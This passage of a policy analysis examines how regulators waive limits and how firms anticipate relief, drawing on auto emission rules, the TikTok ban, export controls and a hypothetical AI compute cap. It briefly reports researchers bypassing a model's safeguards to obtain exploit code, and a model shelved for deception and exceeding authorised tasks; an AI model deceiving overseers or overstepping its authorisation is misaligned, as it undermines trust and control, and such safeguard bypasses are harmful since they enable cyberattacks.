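Four of the companies appealed, and in February 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*). The judges acknowledged that the EPA could in theory shut down the car industry by refusing to certify its cars, but wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on car production. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had said he expected Congress to act if a shutdown was in sight.

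George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had argued for refusing the suspension and relaxing the standards later if necessary. He said a mistaken refusal could probably be corrected, unlike a mistaken suspension, which companies would have relied on. The D.C. Circuit objected that late relief would punish whoever had complied. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, which had concentrated on a less effective type of catalyst. If General Motors fell short, the government would probably lower the standard to what General Motors could achieve. Cleaner cars drove less well at the time, so Ford would have sacrificed performance without benefiting from it. The judges also thought a year's delay would do only modest environmental harm, because the rules for 1974 models already required cars to emit 80% less hydrocarbon than uncontrolled cars.

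Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973 but set interim standards for the year. The figures below, in grams per mile, come from his ruling in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973).

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 national standard | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim standard, national | 1.5 | 15 |
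| 1975 interim standard, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 1975 standard under the 1970 law | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus expected the California standard to require catalytic converters on every new passenger car sold there, about a tenth of the national market. He feared parts shortages and defects if the companies introduced converters everywhere at once, and he wanted each company to gain experience with them before using them on all conventional engines in 1976.

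The Japanese companies Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, had found another way to comply. They planned to sell engines that needed no catalyst and polluted less than conventional engines seemed able to. But nobody at the hearings seriously argued that the industry could meet basic demand in 1975 without conventional engines. Honda had shown that a clean car was possible, but it could not supply the country if Detroit's carmakers had to stop production.

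By the mid-1970s the carmakers had met interim standards, but Congress and regulators further delayed the final ones, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, a trade association for emission-control manufacturers. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* reports that court disputes severely hampered enforcement of the 1970 law as a whole. In 1977 Congress set a hydrocarbon limit of 1.5 grams per mile for models up to 1979 and required the full 90% cut from 1980, five years later than it had first planned. It also allowed waivers on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides for certain manufacturers that lacked the technology.

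Puller cites some analysts who have accused the carmakers of deliberately delaying. The technical problem was also hard, and the record does not clearly distinguish the two explanations. In 1972 Ruckelshaus avoided ruling on whether the companies had acted in good faith, although he criticised them for not working closely with their suppliers. The reason for the delay makes little difference to the mechanism, because shutting down a company costs as much whether it could not prepare or chose not to.

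The carmakers' warnings of economic damage look exaggerated in retrospect. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total new-car sales. But the government usually phased the rules in, so this finding does not show what would have happened if the EPA had enforced the original standards in 1975.

Fuel-economy standards followed a similar course a decade later. Congress had set them in 1975 for models from 1978 onwards. According to Kleit, carmakers petitioned in 1984 and 1985 for relief for the following model years, and the government granted it only as those years began, too late for the companies to redesign their cars. General Motors and Ford generally opposed the 27.5 miles-per-gallon standard, while Chrysler, which had dropped many of its large cars, favoured a higher one. According to Puller, the 27.5 standard was still in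 place in 2006, although carmakers seemed to have used fuel-saving technology to improve performance instead of economy.

In both cases the companies got relief, as they would have expected if they doubted the government's threat. But the emission standards changed what the companies built. The 1973 suspension came with interim limits about half as high as those for 1974, and the industry installed the technology, though later than Congress had wanted.

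The same delay could weaken a compute cap more. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that took effect five years late would allow models as capable as those that take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

### What enforcement would cost in AI

In the example of the five developers, the regulator could afford to enforce the cap against all of them if each added less than 2, rather than 4, to the cost. Under a real cap, the cost each developer added would depend largely on what else it could do with the equipment it had bought.

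A developer could use its chips, buildings and power connections to run permitted models, so a cap would mainly leave idle the equipment that is useful only for joining many chips into a single huge training run. The developer would also lose the income it expected from the larger model, and would still owe any money it had borrowed against that income.

A single developer could use its spare chips to serve customers without much trouble, but if five did so in the same month, they would compete for the same customers and drive down the price of computing. Each would then recover less of its spending, so the cost per company would rise with the number of companies, and the regulator would grant a waiver sooner than the simple example suggests.

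Stock-market listings would spread the losses further. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking public offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Once ordinary savers and pension funds own shares in a frontier developer, they too lose money when the authorities halt its plans, and they can complain to their representatives.

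A cap on training would do little harm to people who already use AI models, because existing models would stay in service. A deployment limit can affect them much more. Delaying a model's release disappoints customers, but nobody depends on the model yet. Recalling it a year later could disrupt every business, hospital and government agency that had built it into its work. They could switch if another permitted model did the job, but not if the authorities had to recall all the leading models for the same fault. Releasing early and widely therefore gives developers some protection against enforcement, and regulators have a reason to settle doubts before release.

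Fear of falling behind China lowers the value of having a cap at all, whether or not any developer has prepared to exceed it, because a cap would slow American developers even if all of them complied from the start. According to AP, the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge, and competition with China is one of the main obstacles to slowing down. If this fear reduced the value of enforcement in the example from 10 to 7, two developers over the cap would be enough for a waiver instead of three.

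Amodei argues that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That may be true of a modest limit, but the argument is weaker for a ceiling like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft treaty addresses the loss of advantage by binding China as well. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

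Frontier developers are also few, so they can coordinate more easily. In September, the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed within days that AI development should slow down. Amodei wants the US government to exempt frontier developers from some antitrust restrictions so that they can work together on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind such a waiver. The Justice Department's case against the carmakers partly supports his objection, because companies allowed to discuss how to comply with a limit can also discuss which demands none of them will be ready to meet.

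### The developer that complies

Shared non-compliance can break down if one company sees an advantage in being ready to comply. In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard and each firm decides how much to invest in cheaper ways of complying. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard before the firms compete for customers. A monopolist invests too little, because success would bring a stricter standard. A firm with competitors also has a reason to invest, because if it can comply more cheaply than they can, a stricter standard will hurt them more.

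Take two firms in a market where the price is 100 minus their total output, and each chooses how much to produce. In a standard formula that Puller uses, each firm earns

(100 − 2 × its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost)² / 9

Suppose two rival firms each have unit costs of 40 and earn 400. One prepares for a new standard and the other does not, so enforcement raises the prepared firm's unit costs to 45 and its rival's to 60. The prepared firm then earns 544, which is 144 more than before despite its higher costs, while its rival earns 69.

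If preparing costs 100, though, it is worthwhile only if the firm thinks the chance of enforcement is above 100/144, or about 69%, assuming the regulator would grant a waiver if neither firm were ready. Companies that doubt the regulator will enforce the rule won't come forward to help it. Puller finds that if firms have a strong enough motive to invest in the hope of making the final standard stricter, a regulator who cannot commit to a standard may even get more clean technology than one who can.

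Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger energy rules. DuPont, a leader in substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation and hurt competitors without substitutes. But a regulator may not want to let the best-prepared company dominate the market. In 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that requiring all refrigerators to match the most efficient manufacturer's could raise antitrust issues.

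An AI developer might gain from enforcement in the same way. A developer that had finished its safety testing and secured its models would benefit if a deployment limit delayed its rivals, and one that could train good models with little compute would benefit from a compute cap. Either could also show the authorities what compliance really costs, which the authorities would otherwise have to learn from companies asking for relief.

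In the five-developer example, if one company complies, four are still over the cap, and enforcement against them would cost 16 for a benefit of 10. The compliant company can make enforcement worthwhile only by lowering the cost per violator from 4 to less than 2.5. It could help do this by providing evidence that its rivals are overstating their difficulties, or by offering to take on their customers. Honda had a cleaner engine but could not take over Detroit's production at short notice. A compliant AI developer might expand much faster, because it could rent the chips that enforcement had left idle.

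## Who can lift a limit, and how it has been done

In Kleit's model, relief can come only from an executive strong enough to overrule its own bureau. In practice, a president can also decline to enforce a law, an agency can license what a rule forbids, a legislature can move a deadline, and a company can rewrite a rule it set for itself. All four have happened since 2025, to limits on a video app, AI models and chip exports, among others. None of these limits was a compute cap, so the cases can show how relief comes about, but not how much computing capacity developers would build in the hope of relief. A developer that hopes for relief also has to consider who could block it in court and whether it would survive a change of government.

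### Declining to enforce a law

American courts rarely make the government enforce a law. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of the drugs in executions, because it had approved them only for medical use. The agency refused. An appeals court ordered it "to fulfill its statutory function", but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

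Justice William Rehnquist gave several reasons why courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. An agency can judge better than a court whether a violation is worth its limited staff and money. An agency that does nothing uses no force against anyone's liberty or property, which are what courts usually protect. When an agency does act, its action gives a court something definite to review.

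Lawsuits are more likely to loosen a limit than to keep it in place, because a developer can normally sue if an agency halts its training run, while people who fear the model will struggle to sue if the agency lets the run go ahead. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has severely limited standing, the right to bring a case, for people who object to government inaction.

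Congress can override this presumption against court review by giving an agency instructions that a court can apply. Under a law on union elections, for example, the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue on finding probable cause to believe that someone has broken the rules. The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its duties. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, listed other situations the decision left open, including an agency's refusal to enforce a regulation still in effect. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the presumption altogether and wanted courts to review refusals to enforce while respecting an agency's reasonable priorities.

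A law capping compute could require the agency to halt every run above the ceiling, which would make it harder for the agency to ignore violations. But someone with standing would still have to sue, and a president might disregard even a clear instruction.

### TikTok, 2024–2026

TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024, Congress passed a law barring app stores and cloud companies from carrying the app from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The House passed it 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously two days before it took effect.

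The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, explains that Congress tried to make the ban rely on the executive as little as possible. A company that broke the law risked a penalty of $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for all 170 million users, so it had reason to comply even if it doubted that the government would act. The bill that the House passed also provided that the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations.

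The law kept TikTok offline in the United States for about twelve hours. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, the cloud companies Oracle and Akamai cut off their services, and TikTok shut itself down in the country. Donald Trump, who would take office the next day, then promised to protect companies that restored it, and Oracle and Akamai did so that evening. On 20 January, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

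Apple and Google waited for written assurance before restoring TikTok to their app stores. According to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban*, the Justice Department assured them in a letter dated 30 January that they could serve TikTok without incurring any liability, and the app returned on 13 February. The cloud companies had resumed service earlier, on much weaker assurances, even though they risked larger penalties. Their penalties would grow with everyone who used TikTok, while an app store was liable only for people who downloaded or updated it.

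The TikTok law let the president delay the ban once, for 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a binding sale was under way. No such sale was under way, and Trump instead issued further orders not to enforce the law. The last, in September 2025, ran for 120 days (Search Engine Journal, *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*). Rozenshtein (2025), in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, argues that these orders gave companies very little legal protection. He thinks even a false certification would probably have protected them better.

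Defendants can sometimes escape punishment by showing that an official told them their conduct was legal, a defence called entrapment by estoppel. Courts may accept it if the official seemed to have authority to interpret the law. They generally reject it if the official only promised not to prosecute, because otherwise a president could cancel any law by promising to ignore it. Courts also ask whether it was reasonable to believe the official. Apple or Oracle would have a hard time arguing that it was, because both had excellent lawyers and had already stopped serving TikTok when the ban began.

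Later letters from Attorney General Pam Bondi seem designed to strengthen this defence. In the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), a set of letters dated 5 April, she told each company that it had "committed no violation of the Act". She also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them, but her letters to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft did not include this promise. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, doubts that even this promise would bind a later administration.

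The government has five years to pursue a violation, so a president who takes office in January 2029 would have about a year left to act on violations from early 2025, and two years for those from early 2026. Akamai warned its investors that there was "no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability", but Oracle told its investors that Trump's orders prohibited any penalty for the period they covered. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* says it is false to imply that the orders had this legal force.

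The huge penalty did little to deter the companies once the president had promised not to collect it. They were probably betting, as Executive Functions suggests, that the next administration would have higher priorities than fighting large technology companies over a popular app. If so, they were very confident. If serving TikTok was worth $1 billion to a cloud company and the penalty was the full $850 billion, the chance of having to pay had to be below about one in 850 for the bet to be worthwhile. The companies may also have expected a court to impose far less than the maximum, or feared that Trump would retaliate if they turned down his offer.

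Few people were in a position to object. A Google shareholder obtained the department's letters through a freedom-of-information request and sued the company over its conduct. But private plaintiffs generally cannot demand that the government prosecute someone else, and Rozenshtein thought the courts were unlikely to order enforcement. He also pointed out that the companies now depended on Trump's goodwill, because Trump could start enforcing the law against any of them at any time. An AI developer that trained above a cap, relying on a similar promise not to enforce it, would have the same problem.

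The dispute ended on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the ban took effect, when TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together own 45% of it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Trump had designated the arrangement a "qualified divestiture" under the law, KION reports. But ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, and the law prohibits the two companies from cooperating to operate such an algorithm, as Huamani (2026) points out in *Trump thanks Xi, hails himself for closing TikTok deal*.

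In June 2025 Rozenshtein argued that China had little incentive to approve a sale of TikTok if it believed Trump would never enforce the ban. China eventually approved one, on terms that left ByteDance with a substantial role. Like the car emission standards of the 1970s, the ban changed what companies did, but later and by less than Congress had required.

### Licences and the order against Fable 5

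A licensing authority can attach conditions to the relief it grants. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two AI models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of partners for defending against cyberattacks.

A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on security testing for frontier models. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. But researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive passed this on to the government.

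On 12 June the department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public notice or comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

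On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list had more than 100 organisations, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

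By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon found, in over 99% of cases, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for the government's tests.

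Anthropic and the government may have negotiated an end to the limit. The order was about foreign nationals, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep them out. Both sides also had reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors might have been wary of a company whose products the government could switch off. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), whose author has since joined Anthropic, observed that the government risked weakening confidence in the whole American AI industry. Bove concluded that the models' return had restored the status quo.

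On the other hand, the order may have worked as a limit should, by holding until Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The company fixed the flaw after the order. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it less clear that the improvement changed the department's mind.

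The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the flaw had been. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

The outcome would be easier to judge if the department had stated its conditions at the start. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have no list of conditions to compare with what the company later did. The new classifier addresses the jailbreak, but nothing Anthropic announced addresses a concern about foreign users as such. The nationality rule looks more like a quick way to get the models off the market than a requirement the department meant to keep.

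The order also shows that a government will sometimes enforce a limit against a very popular product. The department acted against Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. However, it acted against one developer, three days after the release, when customers could still go back to older models or use a rival's. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. This fits the example of the five developers, in which the regulator can bear the consequences of enforcing a limit against one of them but not against most. Informal pressure also reached OpenAI, which at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers at the government's request.

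Courts have little control over this kind of licensing. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on agency procedure and judicial review, whether they impose a limit or lift one. Opponents can still argue that the department has exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground on 23 June.

Legion had a reasonable argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to a model receives an answer, not the model itself, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but the rules do not treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn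 Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped its suit once access returned, so the case did not settle the question.

This kind of relief is fragile because the department could impose a new licence requirement as quickly as it imposed the first, and the next administration will be able to claim the same power. Anthropic has asked for a process set out in law instead.

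### Chips for China

American limits on AI chip exports are closer to a compute cap, because they restrict how much computing power buyers abroad can obtain. But they do not stop anyone from using the chips for a large training run, and the companies that sell the chips mostly do not train frontier models.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped chip exports country by country. Trump's Commerce Department decided not to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it, saying the rule had stifled American innovation. The decision not to enforce was close to the situation Brennan had in mind in *Heckler*, where an agency does not enforce a regulation still on the books, but the exemption for export controls would have made that decision difficult to challenge.

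Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier US limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government stopped those sales too. Three months later it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The Decoder's *Nvidia can resume exports of its H20 AI chip to China* notes that the interruption reportedly cost Nvidia billions of dollars. After such a loss, a company has less reason to design its next product around the current limit and more reason to lobby over the next one.

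The government then relaxed its policy on a more powerful chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security followed on 13 January with a rule, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials used to presume they would refuse such licences, but now consider each application on its merits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on covered chips that companies import into the United States for customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

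Permission did not lead to sales at once. An official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The next day Nvidia said it had a licence for a small number, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty. But Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Beijing would let the chips in, and Nvidia left data-centre sales to China out of its forecast. A waiver from one government may have little effect while another still objects. That would matter for a compute cap like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, under which American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a medium-sized run.

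A later administration could bring back the presumption of refusal just as quickly, but it could not recall chips that Nvidia had already delivered. The effects of waiving a compute cap would also outlast the waiver. If a waiver lasts six months and a training run takes five, the developer can keep the finished model even if the next government opposes the waiver. That government would then need a separate deployment limit to stop the developer from using the model.

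### Postponement by the legislature

When a legislature moves a deadline, it changes the law, so companies that rely on the new date are complying and do not build up liability as TikTok's partners did. The relief also lasts through a change of government, unless the new government persuades the legislature to change the law again.

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman initially answered that there would be no pause or grace period.

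In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments later agreed to it. The duties now apply from December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by European safety laws, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Commission had a practical reason to change course, because European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell companies in detail how to comply. If a company follows such a standard, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without one, it might spend a lot of money on a system that later turned out to be inadequate. Even companies that had started early could not be sure they would be ready. In Kleit's model, the firm fully understands the standard and decides whether to prepare for it. Here the standards were unfinished, and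 enforcing the original date would have punished companies for the standards bodies' delay.

Still, the Commission's proposal came less than five months after its denial. Companies that believed the denial and began hiring compliance staff spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that ignored it lost nothing. The incentive to wait grew after November because, although August 2026 was still the legal deadline, companies could see that they would probably get another sixteen months. A drop in compliance spending at that point would be consistent with a gamble on relief but would not prove one, because the missing standards also gave conscientious companies a reason to wait.

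Opponents have few ways to challenge such a postponement in court. Member states and EU institutions can ask the Court of Justice to annul a law, but private people usually have to show that it concerns them directly and individually. A job applicant worried about biased hiring software would find that very difficult. Opponents have a better chance while the proposal is still before the legislature, which has to debate it in public. But companies hoping for the delay can follow the same debate and adjust their spending long before the vote.

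### Companies that revise their own rules

A company can lift a limit it has set for itself whenever its leaders decide to. Outsiders usually have no contract they can enforce, although some may have other grounds for a lawsuit. New management or a change in the competition can affect whether the company keeps the limit, but a change of government has no direct effect.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. It removed the unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that the world might end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. Such a promise is easy to keep while the dangerous models are still years away, and much harder once the company is about to train them and its rivals are close behind. Kydland and Prescott would expect a policymaker to reconsider at that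 point. Anthropic may have been right that pausing alone would achieve little. It later delayed a training run, but no prior commitment required it to.

OpenAI held to its own standards in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so the temptation to make an exception should have been greatest at that point.

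But OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait. Customers are unlikely to want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so the company might have held this one back even without a safety standard. The delay also lasted only weeks, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the company could still train other models. A compute cap would restrict training, possibly for years, which is much closer to the commitment Anthropic decided it could not keep on its own.

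## How expectations of relief form and what they change

Other companies could also learn from each of these decisions. A developer that saw Trump decline to enforce the TikTok ban, or saw the Commerce Department act against Fable 5, could revise its estimate of q, the probability that the authorities will waive a limit. The size of that revision should depend on how likely different kinds of officials were to make the same decision.

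### Learning from one decision

Suppose developers do not know whether the official in charge of a compute cap is lenient or strict. They put the chance of a lenient one at 0.4. A lenient enforcer waives the cap 80% of the time and a strict one 10% of the time, so the chance of a waiver is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

If the enforcer grants a waiver, developers can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that they are dealing with a lenient one. Of the total probability of 0.38, lenient enforcers account for 0.32, so the new chance is 0.32 / 0.38, or about 0.84. The chance of a waiver next time is then

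0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69

If the enforcer applies the cap instead, the chance of a waiver next time falls to about 0.19 by the same steps. Further decisions change this chance as follows, regardless of their order.

| What developers have seen | Chance that the enforcer is lenient | Chance of a waiver next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| One waiver | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Two waivers | 0.98 | 0.78 |
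| One enforcement | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Two enforcements | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A lenient enforcer is eight times as likely as a strict one to grant a waiver, but a strict enforcer is only four and a half times as likely as a lenient one to apply the cap. With these numbers, it takes two enforcements to undo the effect of one waiver.

A company that prepares to exceed the cap whenever the chance of a waiver is above one in six, like the one in the earlier example, would do so from the start and stop only after seeing two enforcements. A company that needs at least an even chance of a waiver would comply at first, but would begin preparing to exceed the cap after seeing one waiver.

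A waiver also raises expectations of further relief less when even a strict enforcer might have granted it. When the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, for example, the technical standards were not ready, and even a strict enforcer might have agreed to wait. If a strict enforcer would grant relief 60% of the time in such a situation, the waiver raises the expected chance of another in ordinary circumstances only from 38% to 43%. Authorities can therefore limit how much a waiver raises expectations by explaining why the case is exceptional, as long as developers believe them.

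### Acting strict to gain a reputation

A lenient enforcer may apply the cap at first to appear strict to developers. Kreps and Wilson (1982) developed this idea in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* for a dominant company facing a series of possible competitors. Fighting each newcomer costs the company money, but a few early fights may persuade the rest to stay away. Backus and Driffill (1985) applied the idea in *Inflation and Reputation* to governments that want the public to expect low inflation. Kleit's executive, who lets the bureau enforce a standard to keep companies guessing, has the same motive.

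A version with two rounds shows how it works. To keep it simple, suppose that a strict enforcer always applies the cap. In the last round a lenient enforcer has no reputation left to protect, so it always grants a waiver. Let π be the chance that the enforcer is strict and σ the chance that a lenient one applies the cap in the first round anyway. After companies have seen it enforce the cap once, the chance that it is strict is

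π / (π + (1 − π)σ)

Suppose π, the probability companies assign to the enforcer being strict, is 0.6. If a lenient enforcer always applied the cap in the first round, companies would learn nothing from seeing it do so, and their estimate would stay at 0.6. They would then expect only a 0.4 chance of relief in the second round, which would deter companies that need an even chance. A lenient enforcer will therefore apply the cap in the first round if it gains more from those companies' compliance in the second than it loses by enforcing in the first.

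Companies that will act on a one-in-six chance of relief are harder to deter, because they have to be at least five-sixths sure that the enforcer is strict. If lenient enforcers always bluffed, they would not be. If lenient enforcers never bluffed, one enforcement would convince everybody, and then bluffing would be well worth the cost. The balance lies in between, where a lenient enforcer bluffs 30% of the time:

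0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.83

A lenient enforcer will bluff for longer when more rounds remain, because it has more future compliance to protect. It becomes more likely to give in as the last round approaches.

Developers who understand this will learn less from an early enforcement. In the first example, a lenient enforcer applied the cap only 20% of the time. If concern for its reputation raises that to 70% in the early rounds, one enforcement lowers the chance of a later waiver to 0.34 rather than 0.19. This makes the order against Fable 5 hard to interpret, because officials could have issued it whether they meant to restrict dangerous models for as long as necessary or wanted to look firm and settle within weeks.

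### When a strict rule increases borrowing

If few people believe the authorities, a strict rule can make matters worse than no rule. Dovis and Kirpalani (2020) conclude this about public debt in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments*. In their model, the central government has promised not to rescue local governments that get into debt, but it may later be tempted to take money from careful regions and give it to indebted ones. A local government that expects this will borrow too much, because it will bear only a small part of the cost. The central government's reputation is the probability, in the local governments' view, that it will keep its promise.

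One remedy is a debt limit with a penalty for exceeding it. If the central government's reputation is good, local governments expect it to enforce the penalty, so they stay within the limit. If its reputation is bad enough, they ignore the limit and borrow more than they would have without one.

The model has three periods. Local governments borrow in the first, can borrow again in the second and must settle their debts in the third. Without a debt limit, a central government that will eventually give in can easily hide this until the third period. It offers no help in the second, and indebted local governments get by on new loans, expecting a rescue later. Hiding it is useful because doubt about the rescue makes local governments borrow somewhat less.

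Once every local government has exceeded a limit, the central government can appear committed to enforcing it only by imposing penalties that hurt public services it cares about. If it does not value the future highly, it waives the penalties immediately. Local governments therefore learn sooner than they would have without the limit whether the central government is committed to enforcement.

A local government that borrows heavily is betting on a rescue. If it learns only in the last period that none is coming, it has to make all its cuts at once. If it learns one period earlier, it can spread them over two periods. That makes losing the bet less painful, so a government that anticipates this borrows more at the start.

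As a simplified illustration, suppose each unit borrowed is worth 4 to a local government, and cutting its spending by x in one period does harm worth x². It thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will have to repay everything itself. If it finds out at the end, its expected gain from borrowing x is

4x − 0.1x²

which is highest when x is 20. If it finds out one period earlier, it can make two cuts of x/2, which together do half as much harm. Its expected gain is then

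4x − 0.05x²

which is highest when x is 40, so it borrows twice as much. If a strict central government also charged a penalty of 5, it would still borrow 35.

Dovis and Kirpalani prove their result for a federation with many similar local governments and an impatient central government with a poor reputation. Debt limits therefore do harm where overborrowing is most severe and help where it is milder. Dovis and Kirpalani also explain why governments with poor reputations adopt strict rules anyway. A central government that intends to enforce a rule wants the chance to prove it, while one that doesn't will announce the same rule to hide its intentions and then fail to enforce it. In 1997 Brazil's federal government took over the debts of 25 of its 27 states, worth about 13% of national output, and then passed a strict law on fiscal responsibility.

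Their evidence comes from European countries, which they sort by a World Bank index of government effectiveness. Tighter rules for local governments tended to go with smaller local deficits in countries in the top half, and with larger ones in countries at or below the 15th percentile. Dovis and Kirpalani call this suggestive, and it is no more than that, because an effective government may still rescue its regions, and a central government may tighten its rules because it sees deficits growing.

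A compute cap could backfire in the same way if uncertainty was already holding developers back. Without a cap, developers might build a little less than they would like because the state could intervene late, when their data centres are finished. If the government then announces a cap it is not ready to enforce, the first training run that exceeds it will show how strict the authorities are, a year or two earlier than developers would otherwise find out. Developers can therefore start building with less fear, because if the authorities turn out to be strict, there will still be time to cancel chip orders or redesign half-finished data centres to serve customers.

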